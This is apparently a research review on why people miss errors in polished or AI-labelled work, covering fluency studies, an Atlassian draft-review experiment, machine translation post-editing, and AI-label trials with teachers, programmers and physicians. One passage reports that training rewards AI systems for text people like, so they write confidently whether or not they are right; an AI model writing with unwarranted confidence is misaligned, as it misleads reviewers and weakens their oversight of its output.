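Readers may take ease of reading as a sign of truth. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, argue that people expect familiar material to be easier to read than new material, and so mistake easy text for familiar text. A claim that seems familiar also seems widely accepted, so readers check it less. Song and Schwarz cite an experiment in which people were more likely to believe statements such as "Osorno is a city in Chile" when the print colour made the statements easy to read. In another, people were more likely to accept a saying that rhymed ("woes unite foes") than the same idea without the rhyme.

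Readers may also take polish as a sign of effort. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), which discusses research papers produced by AI agents, argues that a rough draft used to give reviewers some idea of the work behind it, and that polished writing at least suggested the author had spent time on it. An AI agent writes up a thin study as smoothly as a thorough one. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) makes the same argument in economic terms: a signal of quality stays reliable as long as careless people find it too hard to fake, and AI has made fluent prose almost effortless to produce.

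A rough calculation shows how much the signal could lose. Suppose that half of all drafts come from careful authors, who polish 80% of their drafts, and half from careless authors, who polish 30% of theirs. The odds that a polished draft comes from a careful author are:

(0.50 / 0.50) × (0.80 / 0.30) = 2.67, or a chance of about 73%

If AI tools raise the two rates of polishing to 95% and 90%, the odds that a polished draft is careful fall to 1.06, a chance of about 51%. A reader who still goes by the old rates will think that 27% of polished drafts are careless, when almost half are. That reader will also expect fewer errors, and so may adopt a stricter criterion.

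*AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) adds that people who write confidently risk their reputations, which suffer over time if the confidence is misplaced. This gives readers some reason to trust a confident style in human writing. Training rewards AI systems for text that people like, so they write confidently whether or not they are right. These arguments are all theoretical and don't establish that reviewers miss more errors.

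Polish may also remove clues about where to look for errors. A clumsy sentence may show where the writer was unsure, and a sudden change of style may show where they pasted something in. If an editor smooths out both, the reviewer has less reason to check one paragraph more closely than another. But polish could help reviewers by removing obvious mistakes that distract them from subtle ones.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If reviewers miss errors because polished text is easy to read, they should get through the polished version faster, and text that is harder to read should make them more careful. If they are responding to apparent effort or completeness, telling them that the draft is unfinished should help, even if the wording is unchanged. If polishing removes clues to where the errors are, telling them this should help much less, because they still won't know where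 to look.

### Atlassian's experiment

The most direct evidence comes from the Teamwork Lab, a research group at the software company Atlassian. It recruited 950 full-time knowledge workers and analysed the responses of 903 after removing suspicious ones. Each person reviewed a colleague's proposal to build a self-help website that would reduce employees' requests to the IT help desk. The researchers planted two flaws: the proposal had no plan for getting employees to use the site, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of by a fall in requests.

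The researchers randomly gave each reviewer one of three versions. The first was a rough draft. The second was the same draft after AI had polished it by correcting the grammar, adding formatting and replacing plain words with business language. The third was the polished draft with the words "Status: Early Draft" and an explicit request for feedback.

| Result | Rough | AI-polished | AI-polished, with label and request |
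|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged the missing plan | baseline | 22% less likely | almost back to baseline |
| Flagged the wrong measure of success | baseline | 15% less likely | almost back to baseline |
| Willingness to give feedback | baseline | 18% lower | back to baseline |
| Rated the draft as highly finished | about 15% | 37% | 21% |
| Thought the author had put in high effort | about 38% | 64% | 69% |

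Atlassian states that reviewers of the polished draft were 2.5 times as likely as reviewers of the rough version to call their draft highly finished, and 1.7 times as likely to credit its author with high effort. The two approximate figures for the rough version come from these ratios.

Every version contained the same two flaws, so subtler errors introduced by AI do not explain why reviewers missed more. The label changed what reviewers expected without changing the proposal, which fits the idea that they had treated the polished draft as finished. Their opinion of the author's effort did not fall when they saw the label, so how finished the draft looked seems to matter more than how much work they thought went into it.

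The loss of clues explains the results less well, because no clumsy sentence could have pointed to a plan that was missing. Rough writing might still have prompted reviewers to read the whole proposal more critically, as the lab had predicted.

Reviewers spent 62% more time on the polished draft and read it 31% more slowly, which counts against the idea that polished text is easier to read. They missed more flaws despite working longer. If both figures refer to reading, the polished draft was between 12% and 24% longer than the rough one. The extra length and the business language could each have made the flaws harder to find. This kind of AI polish is common in offices, but it is not quite the same as correct grammar and fluent wording.

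Some reviewers may have noticed a flaw and kept quiet. Those with the polished draft were less willing to give feedback, perhaps because criticism of finished work seems less useful or less polite. The label came with a request for feedback, which could have made reviewers more willing to speak up without helping them see a flaw they had missed. Atlassian did not test the label and the request separately. It also didn't add the label and request to the rough version, so they might make people more critical of any draft.

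The size of the effect is uncertain because Atlassian gives only relative changes in how often reviewers flagged the flaws. A fall from 50% to 39% and a fall from 10% to 7.8% are both 22% reductions, but the first would matter far more to an organisation. Atlassian describes the reduction as significant without reporting the statistical tests. If each version had about 300 reviewers, a 22% reduction would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if at least a third of the rough draft's reviewers had flagged the flaw. For a 15% reduction, more than half would have had to flag it.

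The results also come from a single document with two flaws, and Atlassian does not report how often reviewers objected to sound parts of the proposal. Without that rate, we can't tell whether polish made reviewers less able to tell flawed parts from sound ones or just less willing to object. A large language model decided which written answers mentioned a flaw. Its mistakes would probably make the difference between the groups look smaller, but they could bias it in either direction if people write differently about polished drafts. Atlassian, a software company, also has an interest in findings that attract readers, and other researchers have not yet replicated this one.

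Polish made little difference to how many flaws managers and people aged 46 and over caught, but people under 30 and entry-level employees caught far fewer in the polished version. Atlassian calls experience a "firewall", which is plausible because someone who has watched a new website fail for lack of users will probably ask about a plan to attract them. But managers are often older, so the managers and the people aged 46 and over may be largely the same people. Finding a clear effect in one group but not in another also doesn't prove that the effect differs between them, especially when each group is only part of a sample of 903.

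### Hard-to-read fonts

If people are less careful when text is easy to read, making it harder to read should make them more careful. Song and Schwarz tested this with the question about Moses and the ark. They showed it to 32 students in either black Arial or grey Brush Script, and warned them that some questions might have no correct answer. In a second experiment, 60 other students were asked what swallowed Joshua, although the story is about Jonah.

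In *Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions*, Allen, Kwon and colleagues (2024) repeated the Moses experiment online with 52 people as a student project. They registered their plan in advance and excluded one person who did not know the story.

| Experiment | Fooled, easy font | Fooled, hard font |
|---|---|---|
| Song and Schwarz, Moses | 88% (15 of 17) | 53% (8 of 15) |
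| Song and Schwarz, Joshua | 47% (14 of 30) | 23% (7 of 30) |
| Allen and colleagues, Moses | 92% (23 of 25) | 69% (18 of 26) |

The hard font helped people spot errors, but it also made them less likely to answer a question correctly when it contained no error. Song and Schwarz asked which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. In the first experiment, 88% of the students who read this in the easy font answered "Switzerland", compared with 53% of those who read it in the hard font. The rest named another country or said that they did not know. Students with the hard font evidently trusted their first thought less, whether or not it was right. A reviewer who lost confidence in a similar way could end up querying passages that are correct.

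All three results point the same way, but each depends on one trick question and a small number of people. Allen and colleagues report a p-value of .04, but a Fisher exact test, which suits such small groups better, gives about .075 for the same counts. Meyer and Frederick did not find the effect when they repeated the Moses experiment, which they report in a larger paper about fonts and reasoning.

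*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) examines the best-known result of this kind. In 2007, Alter and colleagues gave 40 Princeton students three problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Students who read the problems in a hard-to-read font solved an average of 2.45, while those who read them in a normal font solved 1.90.

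Meyer and colleagues combined that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, covering 7,367 people in total. On average, people solved 1.42 problems in the hard font and 1.43 in the normal one. Only the original experiment found a significant benefit from the hard font, and that benefit came entirely from one problem, which 16 of 20 students solved in the hard font and 4 of 20 in the normal font. About half the students in other Princeton samples solved that problem in a normal font, so the original normal-font group had probably done unusually badly by chance.

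In the experiments that measured time, people took slightly longer with the hard font (about 53 seconds, versus 50 with the normal one) but reasoned no better. Atlassian's reviewers also took longer without finding more, so extra reading time is a poor measure of how carefully someone is checking.

Hard-to-read fonts do not seem to help with other kinds of reasoning either. Alter and colleagues had also reported a large benefit (0.64 standard deviations) for judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises. But Many Labs 2, a large international project, found a difference of −0.03, effectively zero, according to FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in a catalogue of replications. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* points out that the early studies counted only correct answers, so their results could reflect either better judgement or a greater readiness to say no.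 Cushing and Bodner found that a hard-to-read font did not improve proofreading either, in *Reading Aloud Improves Proofreading (but Using Sans Forgetica Font Does Not)*.

These experiments make it unlikely that ease of reading alone explains much of what polish does, but they don't rule it out. A font affects how easily people recognise letters, whereas polished prose affects how easily they follow a thought. Ease is also the usual explanation for the well-supported finding that repeated claims seem truer. It is possible that ease makes people more inclined to believe a claim but that difficulty doesn't make them check it.

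### Work that looks finished

If reviewers relax when work looks complete, people would also check an AI system's output less when it produces a finished piece of work than when it only answers in conversation. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) has data on this from users of its AI system, Claude. "Fluency" here means skill in working with AI. The sample was 9,830 conversations with several exchanges each, from one week in January 2026. For each conversation, a Claude model recorded whether the user showed each of 11 behaviours that the researchers associate with good use of AI.

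In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. The users in these conversations gave more detailed directions but did less visible checking:

| Behaviour | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 points |
| Gave examples | +13.4 points |
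| Went back and refined the work | +9.7 points |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 points |
| Checked facts | −3.7 points |
| Questioned the reasoning | −3.1 points |

The sample is large enough that these differences are probably not due to chance. A lack of interest is also unlikely to explain them. Users who refined the work over several exchanges were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who did not. Users who received artifacts refined their work more often than others, so we would expect them to question the reasoning more, but they questioned it less.

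But the data are correlational, because users chose what to ask for. Someone who wants a colourful web page has fewer facts to check than someone who asks about a medical condition. Anthropic offers this as a possible explanation, along with the output's finished appearance. It also notes that users may have checked the output where the researchers could not observe it. A programmer usually tests code by running it, and the author of a report may check it against the sources or show it to a colleague. Someone who doubted a figure and looked it up in another window would be counted as not having checked it.

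The comparison also provides little evidence about polished wording, because Claude's ordinary answers are just as grammatical as its documents. The two differ in whether they look like a finished product. The researchers did not measure whether the output contained errors, so they could not tell whether less checking led to more missed errors. The result is consistent with Atlassian's finding about completeness but is much weaker evidence for it.

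### Rough and fluent machine translation

Machine translation went from rough to fluent within a few years, so it allows a comparison between the two kinds of output. Older statistical systems pieced translations together from phrases in earlier translations, and often produced broken sentences. Neural systems, which Google Translate began using in 2016, write much more natural sentences. Translators correct the output of both, a job known as post-editing.

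*The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* (Yamada, 2019) compared two groups of Japanese students who corrected Google's translation of the same 486 words from Wikipedia's article on Steve Jobs. One group had corrected a statistical translation for a 2014 study, and the other corrected a neural translation from 2017.

| | Statistical | Neural |
|---|---|---|
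| Students | 43 | 28 |
| Major errors in the machine translation | 31 | 10 |
| Major errors corrected, on average | 24.1 | 6.8 |
| Major errors left, on average | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Share corrected | 77.7% | 68% |

The students corrected a smaller share of the errors in the more fluent translation than in the statistical one, but their final versions of it contained fewer than half as many major errors. On average, they rated the effort of correcting the more fluent translation at 79% of the effort of translating from scratch, compared with 75% for the statistical translation.

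The two systems also made different kinds of errors, so fluency may not explain why students missed the neural system's errors. The statistical system left words untranslated, translated too literally and got the grammar wrong, and students can easily spot these errors. The neural system's errors were mostly distortions of meaning, more like those the students made in their own translations. Yamada thinks this is why the students had trouble with them.

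A change in the mix of errors could explain the whole result. Suppose students correct 85% of easy errors and 50% of hard ones, however fluent the text is. If the statistical translation had 25 easy errors and 6 hard ones, they would correct about 24 of the 31, or 78%. If the neural translation had 5 easy errors and 5 hard ones, they would correct about 7 of the 10, or 68%. These figures are invented, but they match Yamada's results almost exactly without any effect of polish.

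The individual sentences support this explanation. The same two sentences caused the most trouble in both the neural and the statistical translations, while the neural system had solved the problems in two other difficult sentences. In one of the two, Gil Amelio, then the head of Apple, "turned to" the company NeXT for help. The neural system translated this as Amelio moving to NeXT, and most students didn't correct it. That sentence accounted for 38% of all remaining errors. In the other, students often noticed that something was wrong but replaced the error with another one.

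Yamada attributes both errors at least partly to the students' limited English. If so, many of the misses did not result from expectation. The two groups also came from different years and partly from different universities. Yamada reports that the difference in their correction rates was not statistically significant.

Mutal, Volkart and colleagues (2019), in *Differences between SMT and NMT Output*, showed three professional translators at Swiss Post places where a statistical or neural machine translation differed from an approved human one. At least two of the three would have changed 69% of the differences in the statistical output but only 15% of those in the neural output. They also agreed less about the neural output, with agreement of 0.17 compared with 0.33 for the statistical output, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

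Mutal and colleagues suggest that errors are easier to identify in statistical output. However, most of the differences in the neural output were acceptable paraphrases, and whether to change one is partly a matter of taste. This measure of agreement also tends to be low when one answer is much more common than the other. The researchers had marked each difference in red, so the translators did not have to find them. The translators disagreed about whether a difference counted as an error, which corresponds to the later stages of a miss, when a reviewer explains an oddity away or decides not to report it.

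A reader who doesn't know the original language can judge a translation only by its wording, and can easily accept a fluent sentence that means something else. Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation*, used software to count such sentences in the output of 36 systems that translated talks from six languages into English. In one example, a Chinese sentence about crows teaching their young became a remark about not having to go to bed. Neural systems consistently made more of these errors than statistical ones, especially when they had little relevant training data. But even in the worst system, fewer than 2% of segments were both fluent and badly wrong.

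That figure leaves out subtler errors. Martindale and colleagues set their threshold by comparing randomly paired sentences, so they counted only translations about as far from the correct meaning as an unrelated sentence. The mistake about Amelio would probably not have counted. The researchers did not test whether fluent errors mislead readers, but they suspect that a reader is more likely to trust a fluent error when the sentences around it are fluent and correct, as they usually are in good output.

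Rough wording can also mislead readers by making correct content seem wrong. Martindale and colleagues note that when people rate translations for both fluency and accuracy, the two ratings are closely related. They suggest that clumsy wording may lower the accuracy rating even when the meaning is right. In a document review, this would produce false alarms. A reviewer may therefore catch more errors in a rough draft simply because they object to more of it, including the parts that are correct.

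### What is known about experts

Atlassian's reviewers were office workers, Yamada's were language students, and most participants in the font experiments were students or members of the public. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have given experts the same content in rough and polished versions and counted the errors they caught.

The most relevant study is probably *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), in which academics edited scientific abstracts. Less experienced writers made fewer definite changes to AI-written abstracts. The researchers suggest that these writers took fluent wording as a sign of quality, while more experienced ones recognised the peculiarities of AI writing. Participants' use of AI and trust in it made little difference to how heavily they edited. The researchers also concluded that editing depended on the participants' writing expertise rather than on the text's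 readability, which is further evidence against a simple effect of easy reading.

Fewer edits do not necessarily mean more missed errors, though. An author may leave an abstract alone because it is good, and many edits concern style. AI-written and human-written abstracts may differ in content as well as polish. The agreement with Atlassian about experience falls well short of showing that experts in a field will not miss errors in polished text.

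*Beyond "Made with AI"* tested whether readers could tell false AI text from true text when both were fluent. When readers were not told where the text came from, they gave the false text an average rating of 6.28 and the true text 5.78, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .43). This shows that fluent falsehoods can pass as true, but not that fluency was the cause, because the readers might have done just as badly with false text in rough prose. Some may also have lacked the knowledge to recognise what was false.

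A few changes to Atlassian's design would make it a good test for experts. Reviewers would check several documents from their own field, with rough and polished versions of the same length, and the researchers would count both detected errors and objections to sound passages. The researchers could also place clumsy wording next to the planted errors in some copies and far from them in others. If roughness helped reviewers find errors only when it was close to them, reviewers would be using it as a clue about where to look. If it helped wherever it appeared, it would be making them more careful overall, and an accurate label such as "early draft" might have the same effect.

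## Whether reviewers check less when told that AI did the work

A reviewer's expectations may also depend on whether the work is labelled as a person's or an AI's. An AI label might reassure reviewers, because computers seem consistent, or make them wary, because AI systems are known to invent facts. Researchers test this with labelling experiments, in which they give everyone the same work with the same error, tell some people at random that a person produced it and the others that an AI did, and compare how well the two groups correct the error.

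In a labelling experiment, only the stated source of the work differs, so polish, the kind of error and the error rate can't explain any difference in the results. For the same reason, the experiment can't show how many errors people miss in real AI output, which may differ from human work in all those ways. A label may also have no effect because people don't notice or believe it.

### Greek teachers and a wrong mark

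*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise in the subject they taught, a list showing which of its five answers were right, and a mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers told about half the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and told the rest that an AI grading system had given it.

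The mark was always wrong by three points. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were right, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version only one was right, so the fair mark was 2. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how much error remained:

remaining error = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

| Version | Remaining error, colleague label | Remaining error, AI label | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
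|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.384 | 1.584 | +0.200 | +0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
| Too lenient | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.117 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

Goulas and colleagues report that the remaining error in the harsh version was 22% larger under the AI label, after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county, age, experience and other characteristics. Without the adjustment, it was 14% larger. Such adjustments are normal and can make an estimate more precise, but because the label was assigned at random, adjusting should not change the estimate much. The gap between the two figures suggests that the size of the effect is rather uncertain.

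If every teacher had either left the harsh mark at 5 or corrected it to 8, the raw averages would mean that 46% left it when it came from a colleague and 53% when it came from an AI. The actual marks varied more, but most of the failure to correct the error evidently had nothing to do with AI.

In the lenient version, the difference between the labels was not significant, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, so the label may still affect lenient ones. Goulas and colleagues analysed the two versions together and report that the label's effect differed significantly between them. If the two adjusted estimates are treated as independent, however, they differ by 0.41 with a standard error of about 0.28, which could easily be chance. The evidence that the label affects harsh and lenient marks differently is therefore weaker than the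 evidence that it affected harsh marks.

The public registration of the experiment, Goulas and Megalokonomou's *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (2024), describes a comparison of human and AI labels among 600 teachers. It does not mention harsh and lenient versions, although part of the registration is private and may mention them. Across both versions, the raw difference between the labels averages only about 0.04 points.

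The teachers hardly had to look for the error, because the list showed them which answers were right. The researchers chose such an easy task to measure deference to the AI separately from difficulty in working out the fair mark. A teacher who left the mark at 5 probably failed at a later stage, by explaining the error away or deciding not to overrule the mark. The result may not apply to errors that a reviewer has to find.

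The experiment also had no version in which the mark was correct. Teachers who were slower to overrule the AI's harsh marks might also have been less likely to wrongly change its correct ones. The headline of Monash University's press release about the experiment, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is therefore broader than the results support.

### Why teachers let the AI's harsh mark stand

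After they had given their own mark, the teachers rated the first grader's ability, intentions, fairness and responsibility, and how well they understood the reasons for the mark. The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the label's effect came through each of these perceptions:

total effect = a × b + direct effect

Here a is how much the AI label changes the perception, and b is how much the perception changes the remaining error when the label stays the same. In the harsh version, a × b was 0.218 for ability, or 73% of the total effect of 0.300, and 0.143 for responsibility, or almost half. The shares add up to more than 100% because the researchers analysed each perception separately and the perceptions overlap.

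Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers deferred to the harsh AI because they saw it as competent and accountable, which implies that strictness makes a grader seem competent. But the teachers rated the grader after deciding on a mark, so those who kept the AI's mark may have rated the grader more highly to justify their decision. The researchers describe their analysis as suggestive.

The reported results also conflict. In the mediation analysis, the AI label went with higher perceived ability in the harsh version. Elsewhere, the paper reports that teachers rated human graders as more able in both versions, though by less in the harsh one. If the AI label lowered perceived ability, a is negative, and a × b can be positive only if b is also negative. That would mean teachers corrected more of the error when they thought the grader was more able, which is the opposite of deference.

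The teachers rated the AI as less fair, less competent and less accountable than a colleague, yet they left more of its harsh error uncorrected. Their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that this gap between what the teachers said and what they did was the most surprising result. Perhaps a teacher sees a colleague's harsh mark as unkind and corrects it, but accepts the same mark from a machine as the neutral result of a rule.

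The label had its largest effects on humanities teachers (0.53 points), teachers who were confident with technology (0.49), those under 51 (0.46) and those with a postgraduate degree (0.44). For the other teachers in each comparison, the effect was small and not significant. The four groups probably overlap, since younger teachers may also be more confident with technology. The researchers warn that some of the differences between groups are uncertain, but nothing in the results suggests that people who know more about technology are better at overruling it.

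### Code with an AI label

Most experiments with programmers have not found that an AI label makes people more accepting. Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, asked 385 people to review a code change and accept or reject a proposed revision to it. The researchers varied whether the revision was correct, how complex the code was, and whether the revision was labeled as written by a human or an AI.

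People accepted more of the wrong revisions when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect, and there was no good evidence that it mattered more in complex code, but Singh and colleagues could easily have missed a modest effect. Even if all 385 people had judged a wrong revision and half had accepted it, the margin of error on the difference between labels would have been about 10 percentage points. A 7-point difference like the one in the simplified version of the Greek results would fall within that margin.

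*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Microsoft in which 447 engineers each reviewed four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. A sentence above each piece said whether AI had helped generate it. Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on how the engineers rated the code or its author, or on how many comments they left.

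The researchers also varied the author's job title, and the engineers rated the same code about 0.15 standard deviations lower when they were told it came from a junior engineer instead of a very senior one. The sentence about AI may have had less effect because it was easy to overlook. The researchers did not ask the engineers whether they had noticed it, but 28 of 238 written responses about AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 about the rest. The researchers counted the engineers' comments but not how many planted bugs they found, so the results do not show whether either label made anyone miss more errors.

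An AI label can make people spend longer on the work. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code. A label attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool. Practitioners who saw the label on a passage looked at it for longer than those who didn't, by up to 60% when the code was complex. Their eyes moved across the code in jumps of about the same length with or without the label, which the researchers take as a sign that the label didn't make them read more thoroughly.

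The label also showed the instruction that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the practitioners used it in their review. They may therefore have spent some of the extra time comparing the code with the instruction. Khojah and colleagues planted faults but did not count how many the practitioners found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

Twelve of the 32 practitioners also used different criteria for AI-labelled code. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and looked for untidy or inconsistent code, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. An AI label could therefore change which kinds of errors a reviewer catches, even if the total stayed the same.

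### When the label is true

Butler and Khojah assigned the label at random in their experiments, so it contained no useful information about the errors in the code. *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used a true label instead. The researchers had 28 people, mostly students, check and repair code that the AI tool GitHub Copilot had written, with 12 bugs in all. They told only half of them where the code had come from.

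| Measure | Told it was AI code | Told nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed | 57.7% | 44.6% |
| Self-rated effort | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Time spent looking at fixed points, per task | 254 seconds | 207 seconds |

The people who knew that the code came from AI fixed more bugs but found that the work took more effort. They did better on eight bugs, the same on three and worse on one. In interviews, participants described AI code as neat but prone to logic errors that a person would be unlikely to make, such as a constructor that gave a lion feathers. A true label may help because reviewers then know what kind of mistake to expect.

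This is encouraging but limited evidence. The groups were small, and the difference in bugs fixed was only just significant (p = .04). The informed group also tended to use Copilot more during the repairs, which may have helped them fix bugs that both groups had noticed. Everyone knew the task was to find and repair errors, so the label was unlikely to make anyone complacent. The comparison group had no label, though most seem to have assumed a human author, since 11 of the 14 had not realised that the code came from an AI.

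Programmers also say they are stricter with AI code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% said they require more evidence to approve an AI-written change than a human-written one. If they still had doubts, 44% said they would block an AI-written change, and 19% would block a human-written one. But the Greek teachers are a reason not to treat stated distrust as evidence of careful checking.

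Records of real projects could show what programmers do, but they don't separate the effect of being told that AI wrote the code from the effect of the code itself. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The reviewers may have been more suspicious of the AI-generated code, or it may have needed more discussion.

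### Physicians and a wrong AI classification

Professionals can also keep believing an AI system's claim as evidence against it accumulates. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with a rare disease and decided whether to give each one a new drug. The physicians were told that an AI had classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. After each decision, they learned whether the patient had recovered.

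The classification was meaningless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups. Its true effectiveness was the difference it made to the chance of recovery:

effectiveness = P(recovery with drug) − P(recovery without drug)

In the first experiment, this was 70% − 20% = 50%. In the second, patients recovered 70% of the time with or without the drug, so it was zero. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100:

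| Experiment | AI classification | Patients given drug | Rated effectiveness | True effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1 | Less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2 | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2 | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians gave the drug more often to patients in the "highly sensitive" group and thought it worked better for them. In the second experiment, they also believed a useless drug worked. They reasonably followed the classification at first, since they knew nothing else about the patients, but their final ratings show that many did not learn from the results.

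Neither experiment had a group of physicians who thought a person had classified the patients, so the results can't show that the AI label caused the mistake. An earlier study by the same researchers, from 2025, suggests the label wasn't necessary, because members of the public showed the same pattern when the classification wasn't explicitly described as AI-based. The mammogram experiment with wrong AI ratings also had no human source for comparison.

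The physicians may have judged the drug partly by how many treated patients recovered, overlooking how many would have recovered anyway. In the first experiment, they gave it to about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, leaving only about three untreated patients for comparison. Their average rating of 69.5 almost matched the 70% recovery rate among treated patients. This can't be the whole explanation, because treated patients in the "less sensitive" group recovered just as often, yet the physicians rated the drug lower for them.

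Vinas and colleagues expected physicians who liked AI, or who considered this system reliable, to follow the classification more closely. They found no such effect in the first experiment and did not measure these attitudes in the second.

### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference between these experiments is that the Greek teachers saw a label on a judgement of someone else's work, while the programmers saw one on the work itself. A mark can carry authority that code does not, and it may seem strict or generous. A bug is neither, so the tendency to defer to harsh AI judgements may not affect code review at all. It could affect the review of documents that contain assessments. For example, a reviewer might accept an AI system's unduly harsh rating of a supplier but question an unduly favourable one. No one seems to have tested this.

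Familiarity with AI could also explain some of the differences, because it affects how competent AI seems. Butler and colleagues describe an earlier study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves rated engineers who used it as less competent. The Microsoft experiment, in which 98% of the engineers used AI to generate code, found no detectable penalty. Tang's participants were more careful when they knew that AI had written the code, and 20 of the 28 had never used Copilot. The Greek teachers who were confident with technology deferred the most. It seems plausible that people become less suspicious of AI work as they get used to it, but these are comparisons between very different groups, and the physicians' attitudes to AI made no detectable difference.

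Reviewers seem to miss more errors when the task is difficult, whoever did the work. Singh's participants accepted more wrong revisions from both humans and AI when the code was complex, probably because it is hard to reject a suggestion without being able to work out the right answer. But a label can affect reviewers even when the task is easy, as it did with the teachers, who could find the fair mark by counting the correct answers.

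Responsibility may be another reason. Butler's engineers saw a sentence that presented AI as a tool, and a named colleague was still accountable for the code. In a 2020 experiment by Huang and colleagues, before modern AI coding tools, changes were instead labelled as the work of either a machine acting on its own or a person, and students accepted slightly fewer of those credited to the machine. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 29% of practitioners gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written change, compared with 15% for a human-written one. Reviewers may therefore treat the same work differently when told "AI helped the author" than when told "AI did this", so results for one label may not apply to the other.

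## What professionals catch in AI drafts and in human ones

Experts also miss many serious errors in human drafts, so a high miss rate in AI drafts does not by itself show that AI is the problem. Some of the clearest figures for human work come from medical journals, where researchers planted errors in manuscripts before sending them to reviewers.

### Errors planted in ordinary manuscripts

Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who sent back reports commented on an average of two of them. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0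 in the third.

Reviewers in the two experiments therefore missed between two-thirds and three-quarters of the major errors, with no AI involved. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* reports that in experiments of this kind, no reviewer found every error and some found none.

Expectation probably caused only some of these misses. A reviewer who knows little about statistics can't recognise a statistical flaw. Reviewers also have to judge a paper's originality and importance, and *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which judging several things at once made each judgement worse. Some reviewers may have noticed an error but left it out because they already had enough reasons to reject the paper. That is unlikely to explain most of the misses, because the reviewers who recommended rejection reported more errors than the rest. More than 60%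 of them mentioned that the researchers had not assigned patients to treatments in a properly random way, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers.

Godlee's team also hid the authors' names from some reviewers. Hiding the names did not significantly change how many weaknesses they mentioned, but it roughly halved the odds that they recommended rejection. Knowing who wrote the paper may have affected the reviewers' recommendations but not what they noticed.

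### Physicians and AI-drafted replies

The best-known experiment on AI drafts gave a similar result. For *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' online messages. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. In one, a child had clear signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that needs urgent treatment, but the draft gave general advice about stomach viruses. Only five physicians flagged the error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

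Epocrates reports that, for each of the four errors, 13 to 15 physicians failed to correct the draft adequately, and that physicians sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts without any edits. Those figures imply that at least four physicians edited each faulty draft but left the error in. One physician caught all four errors, and on average the physicians missed two-thirds of them (PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*).

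That is about the same share as the journal reviewers missed, but the tasks are too different for the similarity to mean much. No physicians reviewed human-drafted replies, so the experiment can't show whether physicians would have caught more errors in those. It was also small. Even if 20 other physicians had checked human drafts with the same four errors, the comparison could have reliably detected only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more.

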